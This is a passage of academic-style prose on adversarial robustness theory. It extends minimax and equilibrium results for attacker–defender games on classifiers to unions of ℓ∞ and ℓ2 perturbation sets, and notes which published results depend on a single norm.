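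Meunier and colleagues state their minimax theorem for one distance and one budget, but their argument also covers a union of closed balls, because the attacker's set of strategies is still compact, as the argument requires. The union needn't be convex, because the attacker's probability distributions still form a convex set. For linear classifiers, the worst-case hinge loss also stays convex, with ε‖w‖\* replaced by the larger of the drops in margin that the two kinds of perturbation can cause.

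Pal and Vidal prove their theorem only for ℓ2 balls, but their argument that the best attack doesn't depend on the defender's shift holds for any set of permitted perturbations. If the attacker can choose from a union of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls, the best attack at each point is the strongest perturbation from whichever ball allows the larger drop. This attack and the defender's best shift form an equilibrium if the linear approximation is correct everywhere the players' combined perturbations can reach.

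If the attacker can use different kinds of perturbation, FGM is no longer always the best attack, and a robust set can be empty. In the first example, an attacker who adds to the input lowers the score by 1.45, while a defender with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15 can raise it by only 0.75. A point with label +1 and a score below 0.70 is therefore misclassified whatever the defender does. The same argument applies to rotations, but they can move an image so far that the linear approximation is unlikely to hold.

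Other results depend more closely on one norm. Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium divides features into robust and non-robust ones according to an ℓ∞ budget, and in Tramèr and Boneh's data an ℓ1 attacker reverses that division. Pinot and colleagues' proof that no pure equilibrium exists uses a strip along the boundary whose width equals a single budget. Cohen and colleagues' certificates are for ℓ2. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, justify a training penalty on correlated weights with a bound on robust error in new data. That bound is also for ℓ2, though they test the method against several norms.
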